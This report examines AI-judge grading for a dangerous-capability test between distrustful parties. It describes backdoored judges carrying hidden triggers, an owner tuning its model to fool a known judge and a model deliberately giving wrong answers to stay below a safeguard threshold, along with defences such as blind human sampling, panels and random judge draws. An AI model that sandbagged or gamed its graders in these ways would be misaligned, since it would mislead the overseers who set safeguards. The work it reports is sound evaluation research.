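A judge could change the outcome by misgrading only a few answers. If the tested model gets 176 of the 400 questions right, its true pass rate is 44% and the owner has to add the extra safeguards. A judge that marked 17 of those correct answers wrong, and graded the rest accurately, would bring the count down to 159, just below the threshold.

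The evaluator could test the judge thoroughly beforehand and still miss a hidden signal, because the judge behaves normally until the signal appears. If the signal appears by chance in one of every billion ordinary answers, an evaluator that tests 10,000 answers has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering it. Good results on those answers would be evidence that the judge is accurate on ordinary text, but they would barely reduce the likelihood that it has a hidden signal.

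### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings even a cleverer search can't solve this problem. It considers a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The paper's example is a bank's program for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the program's decision by altering an application very slightly. The bank's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor because ordinary applications wouldn't trigger it.

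The paper's most general result applies to any classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that a tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original, even if the tester can query both versions on inputs of their choice. This holds for any efficient testing method, but not for a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also depends on.

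That result covers a tester who can only query the classifier. The group also proved a stronger result for a tester who can read all the weights and training data, but only for two training methods, one using random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. Neither method resembles the training of a large language model. The proofs also need stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are, one related to lattices and the other to finding hidden patterns in random data.

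A judge that returns pass or fail is a kind of classifier, so the first result is a serious warning about relying on tests. It doesn't transfer perfectly, because the paper treats inputs as lists of numbers that someone can change by small amounts, while a judge reads text. Using the backdoor also requires altering each input with the key. In an enclave, the tested model or its inference code would have to do this while writing the answers, and the evaluator may be able to review the code. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that an AI company could plant a perfectly hidden backdoor in a language-model judge today. But it does mean that the evaluator can't treat a clean test record as proof that the judge has no backdoor, and a cruder backdoor than the theorem describes could also escape ordinary testing.

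Goldwasser and colleagues considered several defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The trainer could prove that it followed an agreed training procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, but such proofs take much more computation than the training itself. They also don't help much if the client is paying for the trainer's expertise and has no procedure of its own to prescribe. The client could train the finished model a little more, but the group showed that some backdoors survive this.

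Another defence is to add random noise to each input so that small alterations lose their effect. This works only if the client knows roughly how large the alterations are. For a judge, the closest equivalent might be to have an independent model paraphrase every answer before grading. Paraphrasing could remove a signal that depends on exact wording, but a signal in the order of the arguments might survive. An inaccurate paraphrase could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

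### What blind human checks can still catch

A bias can change the score only by changing grades in the actual test, so the parties can look for its effects without finding the signal. After the tested model has written its answers, the enclave can pick some at random for human experts to grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge has wrongly failed 17 of 400 answers and the experts grade a random 100, the chance that they see none of the 17 is only about 0.7%. If the experts and the judge agree on all 100, there are probably no more than about 10 wrong grades in the whole test, because a sample of that size would miss all of 11 wrong grades only 4% of the time.

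Real judges also make honest mistakes, so a few disagreements would not prove that anyone had cheated. If 17 errors were planted, the experts would find about four in their sample, and four honest errors would look much the same. The parties don't have to decide which kind they found, because correcting the score for the judge's error rates works for both. But a sample of 100 would contain only about 44 correct answers, and the corrected score would be uncertain by roughly 4 points either way, which is as large as the gap between 44% and the threshold. When the result is this close, the experts may have to grade most of the answers.

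Another reason to draw the sample from the real test is that the owner could leave a hidden signal out of any examples it submitted in advance. The enclave should pick the sample only after the answers are final, so that the tested model can't behave differently on the answers people will read.

The experts also make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a second review of 84 responses on which an automatic grader and the first human label disagreed. New reviewers, who saw only the request and the response, sided with the first label on 66 and with the grader on 18, so the first label was probably wrong in about a fifth of the disagreements. They didn't review cases in which the grader and the first label agreed, so any mistakes the two shared would have gone unnoticed. A fuller check would mix some of those cases into the second round.

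### What each party gains and loses

| | The evaluator supplies the judge | The owner supplies the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator** | It gets a judge trained on its own rubric and can keep it secret for later tests. It has to persuade the owner and outsiders that the judge is fair. | It may get a stronger grader for difficult questions. It has to let the owner's program read its reference answers, and it can't rule out a hidden signal. |
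| **Owner** | It avoids revealing a judge of its own. It has to accept grades it can't examine from a program that reads all its model's answers. | It keeps its model's answers away from the evaluator's judge and knows how the judge works. A favourable result is less convincing to outsiders. |

The two choices also differ in who can check the judge. If the owner supplies it, the evaluator's experts already have the questions and reference answers, so they can check it by grading a sample of the model's answers themselves once the owner lets them read some. Google DeepMind let AVERI read responses in the August 2026 pilot. If the evaluator supplies the judge, the owner's experts can't do the same without seeing the secret questions. The owner would need an outside auditor or have to trust the evaluator to report its own judge's mistakes.

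## A neutral open-weight judge

Both parties can download an open-weight judge and test it on their own machines for as long as they like. Once they agree on it, they can fix the choice by its weight hash.

The evaluator can test the judge on its real questions without revealing them, because the model runs on the evaluator's own computers. The owner can write similar questions about laboratory work, have its experts grade some answers, and compare their grades with the judge's. If the two sides get very different error rates, they can discuss the owner's questions openly to find out why.

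A downloaded model also stays the same. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, points out that providers can't change or withdraw open models that people already use. The parties could therefore use the same judge to grade next year's model.

### A model as the trusted third party

Two parties who distrust each other have traditionally needed either a go-between they both trust or a cryptographic protocol. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argued in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) that a capable machine learning model could be the go-between. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

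The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the input and output. For the millionaires' problem, they might choose Google's open-weight model Gemma, accept only two whole numbers as input, and allow only "first" or "second" as output. In another of the group's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data safely, but the company doesn't want to reveal its code. The agreed model reads the code and may answer only YES or NO. A judge that reads secret answers and returns a pass or a fail works the same way.

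Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements:

- The model must be stateless, which means that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. A judge should start afresh for every answer, so that nothing in answer 12 can affect the grade for answer 13.
- The system must fix in advance where information can flow, and the parties must be able to verify that it is using the right model, prompt and limits.
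- The model must be good enough at the task and behave as both parties expect.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The group calls its guarantees heuristic and therefore weaker than cryptographic ones. It thinks this is partly unavoidable, because people can't always translate a request in ordinary language into a precise mathematical function. It also assumes that someone has already checked the model for backdoors, which may be very difficult given the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues.

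A model can fail at a task that is easy for ordinary software. In a small experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked to check whether a network was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. It more often wrote a correct program for the check. Newer models would probably do better, but the parties should still leave exact tasks, such as counting passes, to ordinary code.

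*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* presents the first implementation of the idea. It reports that an enclave doesn't stop a model from repeating secrets in its output, so its design has Qwen3-8B supervise the other models. A judge that can output only a pass or a fail largely avoids this problem.

### What makes a judge neutral

An open-weight model can still have closer ties to one party than to the other. Before accepting one, each party should ask who made it, in which country, what data it was trained on, and which models it was derived from.

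| | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Maker | Does the maker compete with either party, invest in it or do business with it? Does it also make the tested model? |
| Home country | Do that country's laws or politics affect how the model handles the subject of the test? Would either party's government object to it? |
| Training data | Could the data include the test questions? Does it include many answers from one party's models? |
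| Ancestry | Did the maker start from one party's model, or train on text that such a model wrote? |

The judge's maker matters because judges can favour answers from their own model family, and a rubric may not remove that preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't isolate favouritism toward other models in the family. For judges' own answers alone, the effect was 1.22 places with a five-part rubric and 1.26 without it.

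Not every judge shows this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, whose makers release open-weight models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most judges gave related models too much credit, but the two Llama judges gave them too little on a health benchmark. The parties should measure the effect on the kind of question their evaluation uses.

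A judge's ancestry can matter even if its maker has no connection to either party. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to answers they rated as more probable text, and that accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. If a maker trains its judge on text from the owner's models, the judge may assign a higher probability to text in the owner's style. Makers rarely publish all their training data, so a party may have to ask the maker or look for signs of favouritism in the judge's grades.

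The judge's home country matters less in an enclave than online. The judge has no connection to its maker, so neither the maker nor its government can read the questions or change the model during the test. But the maker's training choices still affect how the judge behaves. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, although repeating the request a few times got around this. A judge from any country might refuse to read answers about hazardous laboratory work. The parties need a rule for refusals, because counting them as fails would lower the score and benefit the owner.

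The maker could also have planted a backdoor before releasing the model. To use it, someone would have to alter the tested model's answers or the evaluator's reference answers, so the maker would need help from one of the parties. This is another reason to ask about business ties.

### Two rivals choose a judge

Suppose an American AI company owns the tested model and a Chinese AI laboratory is the evaluator. They consider three open-weight judges: gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI in the United States, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot in China, and Mistral Large 3 from Mistral in France.

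If the owner is OpenAI, the parties should rule out gpt-oss-120b because it belongs to the tested model's family. If the owner is another American company, the evaluator may still ask about that company's business ties to OpenAI. The owner will ask about the evaluator's ties to Moonshot, and whether Moonshot trained Kimi on text from American models. Mistral Large 3 comes from neither party's country, but its maker may also have commercial ties to one of the parties.

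The parties could settle much of this by experiment. They would collect answers from American, Chinese and European models, have experts from both sides grade them without knowing which model wrote which, and run all three judges on the same answers. They would drop any judge whose sensitivity or specificity was noticeably different for one party's models, then choose the most accurate of the rest, even if it was not the French one.

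Ruling out models from one country can leave the parties with a less capable judge. In May 2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, Kimi K2.6 scores about 152 and gpt-oss-120b about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That 11-point difference is larger than the average gap between the best open and closed models in the same figures.

### How far behind open models are

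That average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The delay is longer in other comparisons.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
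| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI (2026) is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM is a series from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed.

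These comparisons suggest that an open judge will usually be less capable than a new frontier model whose answers it grades. The gap may be larger if the owner hasn't released the tested model yet, because most of the comparisons use already public models. However, none of them measured grading, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

### Why grading can be easier than answering

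A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether the tested model's response is correct. With a reference answer, it only has to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing in the context of the question.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer difficult mathematics questions, then measured how well several graders agreed with a program that can check such answers exactly. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

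DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 at grading without reference answers and 0.98 with them. Qwen3-1.7B, which is almost 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with reference answers, much better than DeepSeek-V3 without them.

The group then tested science and general knowledge questions whose answers no program could check. Two people graded 800 responses from four leading models on each of two benchmarks. Given reference answers, even Qwen3-4B agreed with the human graders almost as closely as they agreed with each other. When leading judges had no reference answers, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. In the running example, such errors would make the tested model look more dangerous than it is.

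A small judge is also easier to run. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, which would require eight processors like the 94-gigabyte H100 in the *Trusted Model Environment* experiments. Qwen3-1.7B needs less than 4 gigabytes even at two bytes per parameter, so it could fit in memory alongside many tested models.

These results apply only to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that lacked a single correct answer or made no sense without the multiple-choice options, which cut the data by more than half. A question such as "How could a technician prevent this sample from degrading?" may have several good answers. For such questions, the evaluator would need to list every acceptable answer or write a rubric, and the judge's task would be harder.

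### How open judges compare with closed ones

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared 18 judges on 2,458 items. For each item, a judge had to decide whether a piece of work met one requirement from a rubric. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), or a record of an AI system writing software, averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every item and resolved their disagreements.

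The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in percent. A judge that guesses would get 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Software records |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 88.1 | 71.6 |
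| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human graders | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On the research reports, Kimi K2.6 ranked second overall, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Open judges were further behind on the software records, where they had to find evidence scattered through much longer text. Answers of a few hundred words about laboratory work are closer in length to the reports, which is encouraging, but neither set tested hazardous biology.

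The parties can also use balanced accuracy to estimate how much precision they would lose with a weaker judge. If b is balanced accuracy as a fraction, Youden's J is 2b − 1. On the reports, J is about 0.89 for the best closed judge and 0.84 for Kimi. The correction for the judge's errors divides by J, so using Kimi would, other things being equal, widen the margin of error by about 6% on the reports and about 15% on the software records. The parties could make up for this by grading more answers, and many would probably accept the extra grading to have a judge they can both inspect.

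A judge that does well on one benchmark may not grade accurately in another subject. *LexRubric* (2026) compared Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight judge, with three legal experts on answers from six models. The judge and the experts agreed on 79.4% of rubric items on average. If a judge disagreed with experts that often in the laboratory test, its errors could easily exceed the gap between the score and the threshold.

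Clear rubrics seem to help judge models agree with human graders. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges, including open-weight models, were closest to human graders on the rubric that was easiest to verify. Their agreement with humans on that rubric was 88% as high as the humans' agreement with each other, compared with 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

If both parties run the same public judge on the same answers, they may get identical grades because the judge makes the same mistakes each time, so matching grades don't show that the judge is accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) argues that stable scores from open judges don't establish that humans would agree with them.

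### What an owner can learn from its own copy

The main disadvantage of a public judge is that the owner can tune the tested model to it. The owner can run an identical copy of the judge millions of times, without the evaluator knowing, and learn which kinds of answer it grades wrongly. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make such offline preparation efficient, which they give as one reason these models might not be the best choice. MLCommons keeps its own judge secret partly to prevent this kind of tuning.

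The owner doesn't know the secret questions or reference answers, so its tuning has to work on questions it has never seen. This makes tuning the judge harder but may not prevent it. Suppose the true pass rate is 44% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 on ordinary answers. Correcting for those error rates would give a score of 44%. If tuning reduced the judge's sensitivity on the tested model's answers to 0.87, and the parties still used the old error rates, the corrected score would fall to 39.9%. The owner would avoid the extra safeguards by getting the judge to fail about one more of every 12 correct answers.

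*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides evidence that training can influence a judge in this way. It tested judges on models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The average bias in favour of the trained model was 23.6% when the judge had written the text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had written it, and 2.8% when the text came from a different series in the same family.

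Nobody in that study tried to deceive the judge, so deliberate tuning might have a larger effect. But the bias raised the trained models' scores, which would help an owner in a test of safety or quality. Gaming the laboratory test would require the opposite, a model whose correct answers look wrong to the judge, and the study doesn't show how easy that would be. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether models could game their judges either, so their high agreement figures apply to ordinary answers.

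An owner that wants a low score could also train the model to give answers that are actually wrong. Changing the judge wouldn't solve this, since human graders would give a low score too. The parties would need other tests to find out whether the model could have answered correctly.

The evaluator can also study the public judge to find wording for the evaluation's questions or reference answers that makes the judge more lenient or stricter.

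### Making offline study less useful

One defence is to choose the judge only after the owner has uploaded its final weights or committed to their hash. The owner could still prepare for all of the few strong open models, but finding answers that mislead every one should be harder than misleading a single known judge. Choosing at random among several judges would make preparation harder still.

The parties could also use a judge released after the owner had committed its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 was available by October, so the parties might not have to wait long. The owner couldn't have studied the new judge before committing, although the judge might share weaknesses with an older version. The parties would have less time to examine it, so they should prepare a calibration set and agree on maximum error rates in advance.

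Under another proposal, the public judge would still do the grading, but each side would add a private input filter that looks for suspicious text before the judge reads it. The evaluator's filter would check the tested model's answers for signs of tuning. The owner's filter would check the questions and reference answers for wording meant to influence the judge. Neither side could inspect the other's filter, so neither could practise getting past it.

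A private filter must not decide how an answer is scored. If the evaluator's filter wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary answers, it would flag about eight of the 400. Automatically counting those as passes could raise the score by up to two percentage points. Flagged answers should instead go to agreed reviewers, with a limit on how many each side can send. The filters also process secrets, so their output needs the same limits as the judge's. The owner must not learn which reference answers its filter flagged. Private filters are still a proposal, and the parties would need to test them before relying on them.

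The parties can also have experts grade a random sample of answers, as they could with an owner's judge, because an answer that misleads the judge may not mislead a human. If 44 answers in a sample of 100 are correct, a judge with its usual sensitivity of 0.95 would wrongly fail about two of them, and one with a sensitivity of 0.87 about six. If the experts find six or more such errors, they should grade many more answers, because an untuned model would make that many only about 2% of the time.

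## Grading with more than one judge

Instead of agreeing on a single judge, the two parties could each supply one and send disagreements to a neutral judge, let a panel vote, or draw one judge at random from a list after the tested model has written its answers. A neutral judge or a panel can correct some of the judges' mistakes, while a random draw only makes it harder for the owner to tune the tested model to the judge.

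### One judge from each party and a neutral tie-breaker

The procedure could work as follows:

1. Each party submits a judge before the test, and the two choose a neutral open-weight model as the tie-breaker.
2. Inside the enclave, the evaluator's judge and the owner's judge grade every answer separately.
3. A short program compares the grades. If they match, the grade is final.
4. If they differ, the tie-breaker grades the answer without seeing the other grades, and its decision is final.
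5. The program adds up the passes and releases only the total.

Suppose each party's judge gets 10% of the answers wrong. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the answers, so they disagree on 72 of the 400. They are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 4 answers. Those 4 are never sent to the tie-breaker, because the two wrong grades match.

If two judges each misgrade 10% of 400 answers, and half of each judge's mistakes fall on the same answers, the judges disagree on only 40 answers and are both wrong on 20. Parties who saw 40 disagreements and assumed the judges' mistakes were independent would estimate each judge's error rate at about 5.3% and expect about one shared mistake. When humans check a sample of the grades, they therefore need to include answers on which the judges agreed.

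If the tie-breaker also gets 10% of the disputed answers wrong, the final grades include about 11 errors when the mistakes are independent and 24 when half are shared, compared with 40 for a single judge.

### When each judge favours its own side

These figures assume that both parties submit honest judges, but each has a reason not to. Suppose the evaluator wants a high score, the owner wants a low one, and the tested model gets 176 answers (44%) right. Honest judges and the tie-breaker each independently misgrade 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table gives the expected number of passes. Extra safeguards are required at 160 passes.

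| | Owner's judge is honest | Owner's judge fails everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator's judge is honest** | 177 | 145 |
| **Evaluator's judge passes everything** | 217 | 181 |

The owner gets a lower score by submitting the biased judge, whatever the evaluator does. The evaluator always gets a higher score by submitting a biased judge. If both submit biased judges, the judges disagree on every answer and the tie-breaker grades the whole test alone.

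Real judges could be biased in much subtler ways. If 140 answers are clearly correct, 220 are clearly wrong and 40 are close, each party's judge could grade the clear ones correctly and favour its own side on the rest. The tie-breaker would then decide all 40 close cases, and the owner would have to add the safeguards if the tie-breaker passed 20 of them. The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters most, and the parties should test it on answers that are hard to grade, since its error rate on ordinary answers may understate how often it gets the hard ones wrong.

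A company's judge may not favour its owner by default. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' own answers to multiple-choice questions to grade other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because judge and model tended to pick the same wrong answers. Such overrating would hurt the owner in the laboratory test, so an owner that wanted a favourable judge would probably have to train or prompt it to be strict.

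The parties can partly protect themselves by treating the three judges as one and measuring their combined error rates on human-graded answers. If only the owner's judge is biased, as in the top right of the table, the combination has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.99. Correcting the score of 36.2% for those rates gives 44% again. The parties could also send disputed answers to human graders cleared by both sides to read the secret material.

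### A panel that votes

For a fixed panel, the parties agree on an odd number of judges before the test. Every judge grades every answer separately, and an answer passes if most of the judges pass it. The parties also need a rule for when a judge refuses to grade, because a refusal can leave an even number of votes.

Three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority with a probability of

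0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

That leaves about 11 wrong grades out of 400, the same as with the tie-breaker. The two designs always give the same result if they use the same three judges, because the tie-breaker's vote matters only when the other two disagree. But a panel can be made up entirely of judges that both parties accepted, so neither party has to let the other's hand-picked judge vote.

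Shared mistakes remove much of the benefit. If all three judges misgrade the same 5% of answers, and each makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring its error rate to 10%, the majority is right only about 94.2% of the time and gets about 23 answers wrong.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies share more mistakes than one might expect. On one set of questions in the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. This overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

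Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern when models acted as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with the same accuracy would reach about 98%.

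The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation among those three was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In the example where two judges share half their mistakes, the correlation is 0.44, close to the average of 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues measured between leading judges from different companies. The less favourable example is therefore the more realistic one.

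The formula measures how much statistical information the votes contain, not how accurate a majority will be. It also shows why the parties can't treat three judges' grades on 400 answers as 1,200 separate observations. Doing so would shrink the standard error from about 2.4 points to 1.4, although the number of questions hasn't changed. In some of the group's comparisons, the same shortcut produced a statistically significant result 28% of the time when the proper test didn't.

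Unanimous votes can be wrong too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task that resembles comparing an answer with a reference. In the main test, all nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their vote was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge, and in two further tests it was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate. However, many items were ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

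*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the evidence closest to rubric grading. It compares ordinary judge models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted grades without writing any text. Despite the different design, on criteria with several possible grades the ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from independent judges. They repeated 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about 48% expected. When the second judge was one of the cheaper models, using a decision model first and sending its uncertain cases to that judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

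Combining strong and weak judges makes errors more independent but also more frequent. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between leading judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 judges reached 91.5% accuracy, below the 93.3% of the three leading judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Larger open-weight judges might be more accurate but share more of the leading models' mistakes.

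The parties should therefore test the whole panel on their calibration set and compare it with its best member. A panel that does no better may still be worth using, because two parties who distrust each other can find it easier to accept than any single judge.

### The institutes' test with two judges

The network of government institutes that tested judges in ten languages also tried using two judges to grade AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which the network published in January, describes the test. It covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely.

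Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools, and two others graded the full record of each attempt. One judge was a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model whose developer claimed support only for English. Human annotators then labelled the same attempts. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators, but made them available for reference.

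The large judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of pass-or-fail verdicts, depending on the language, and the small judge disagreed with them on 23% to 41%. At those rates, a judge would disagree with human graders on 60 to 164 of the 400 laboratory answers. The rates don't measure judge error alone, because the annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as harmful, and each combination of model and language ran only once.

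Both judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. Some judges passed an agent that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, which the humans counted as a failure. If two judges are lenient in the same way, they will often agree on a wrong pass, so the case won't go to a tie-breaker.

In other cases, the judges mistook a malicious task for a harmless one. France's institute pointed out that the organisers already knew which tasks were malicious, and wrote a version of the judge prompt without that question. Giving both judges facts that the parties already know may prevent some shared mistakes with fewer resources than adding a third judge would take.

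### Drawing one judge at random

To pick a judge at random, the parties first agree on a list of judges and measure each one's error rates. They draw the judge only after the owner has uploaded its final weights and the tested model has written its answers. The owner could still tune the model to every judge on the list, and the evidence on shared mistakes suggests an answer that misleads one judge may mislead others.

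The parties need a random number that neither controls. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) illustrates the problem with a divorced couple in different cities who want to flip a coin for the car. Neither will accept the other's word for how the coin landed. To solve this, each party commits to a secret number before learning the other's, as if sealing it in an envelope.

With three judges numbered 0, 1 and 2, the parties could do the following:

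1. Each party picks 0, 1 or 2 at random, adds a long random string, and sends the other a hash of the two together. Without the string, the other party could hash all three numbers and see which one matched.
2. Once both have received a hash, they reveal their numbers and strings. Each checks that the other's match the hash, so neither can switch numbers.
3. They add the numbers and divide by 3. The remainder identifies the judge. If both picked 2, the sum is 4, the remainder is 1, and judge 1 grades the test.

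If either party picks at random, every judge has a one-in-three chance, however the other party picks.

The party that reveals last already knows the result, so it can still cheat by quitting. Beimel, Omri and Orlov explain in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that this can raise a cheater's chance of winning a coin toss from 1/2 to 3/4 if the honest party responds by flipping its own coin. They cite a 1986 proof by Cleve that more rounds of messages can reduce this advantage but not remove it. In the draw among three judges, an owner that could force one new draw would reduce its chance of getting the judge it liked least from 1/3 to 1/9. The parties can remove the incentive to quit by agreeing that if one doesn't reveal its number by the deadline, the other chooses the judge.

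A random draw doesn't change the average error rate, and it can make the result depend on luck. If the parties drew between the two judges that scored the same model at 35.5% and 42.5%, the draw would decide whether the owner had to add the extra safeguards, unless they corrected the score for the chosen judge's errors. The parties could instead draw a judge for each answer, which would give an average score of 39% with those two judges. Keybase's *cryptographic coin flipping* shows how participants can turn their combined secrets into a long stream of random numbers, so the parties wouldn't have to repeat the exchange 400 times.

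### What the extra judges cost

Grading 400 answers takes 400 grades with a single judge drawn at random and 1,200 with a panel of three. With a tie-breaker, it takes 840 to 872 grades in the two examples with honest judges.

Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.063 for 5,003 verdicts from Jev. Among the ordinary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 66 times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times, or about $20. At those prices, 1,200 verdicts would cost from about $0.44 with Luna to about $4.90 with Gemini. With many requests running at once, the full set took Luna about 14 minutes and DeepSeek 105. Grading five requirements separately would multiply the cost by about five.

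These are prices for online services, and in an enclave the parties would pay for the hardware instead. They could run the judges one after another, so the enclave would need only enough memory for the largest. People's time is likely to cost more, since both sides have to examine every judge and measure its error rates. If the judge is drawn at random, they have to do this for the whole list, even though only one judge may grade the test.

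## Who may prompt, fine-tune or replace the judge

A neutral model is no longer a neutral judge once one party writes its instructions. The evaluator could tell it to give the benefit of the doubt, or the owner could tell it to fail anything incomplete, without changing its weights. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two prompts asking for the same thing in different words led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. The study therefore treats "the model-prompt pair" as the judge, not the model alone.

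### One sentence in the rubric

Suppose one of the 400 questions asks how to store a protein sample for a month. The reference answer has three steps: add a chemical that stops the protein from breaking down, divide the sample into small tubes, and freeze them. In each row below, changing one sentence of the rubric turns a fail into a pass.

| The tested model's answer | Sentence that fails it | Sentence that passes it |
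|---|---|---|
| It divides and freezes the sample but doesn't mention the chemical. | "Pass an answer only if it gives all three steps." | "Pass an answer if it gives at least two of the three steps." |
| It gives the same two steps. | "Fail an answer that leaves out a step." | "Fail an answer that leaves out a step, unless a trained technician would take that step anyway." |
| It begins with "I can't help with that" and then gives all three steps. | "Fail any answer that contains a refusal." | "If an answer contains a refusal, ignore it and grade the rest." |

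All six sentences are defensible. If 145 of the 400 answers include every step and another 24 omit one, a rubric that requires every step gives a score of 36.25%. A rubric that allows one omission gives 42.25%, and the owner has to add the extra safeguards.

Correcting the score for the judge's errors can't settle which rubric is right, because the human graders who measure those errors also follow a rubric. The parties still have to agree on its criteria.

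### How far wording moves the score

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Changing only the surface wording moved that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

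Other results varied much less, with a range of 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, the closest match to the laboratory test. Few responses to those requests counted as harmful under any prompt, however, so the result had little room to vary. Zhang had no human grades for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

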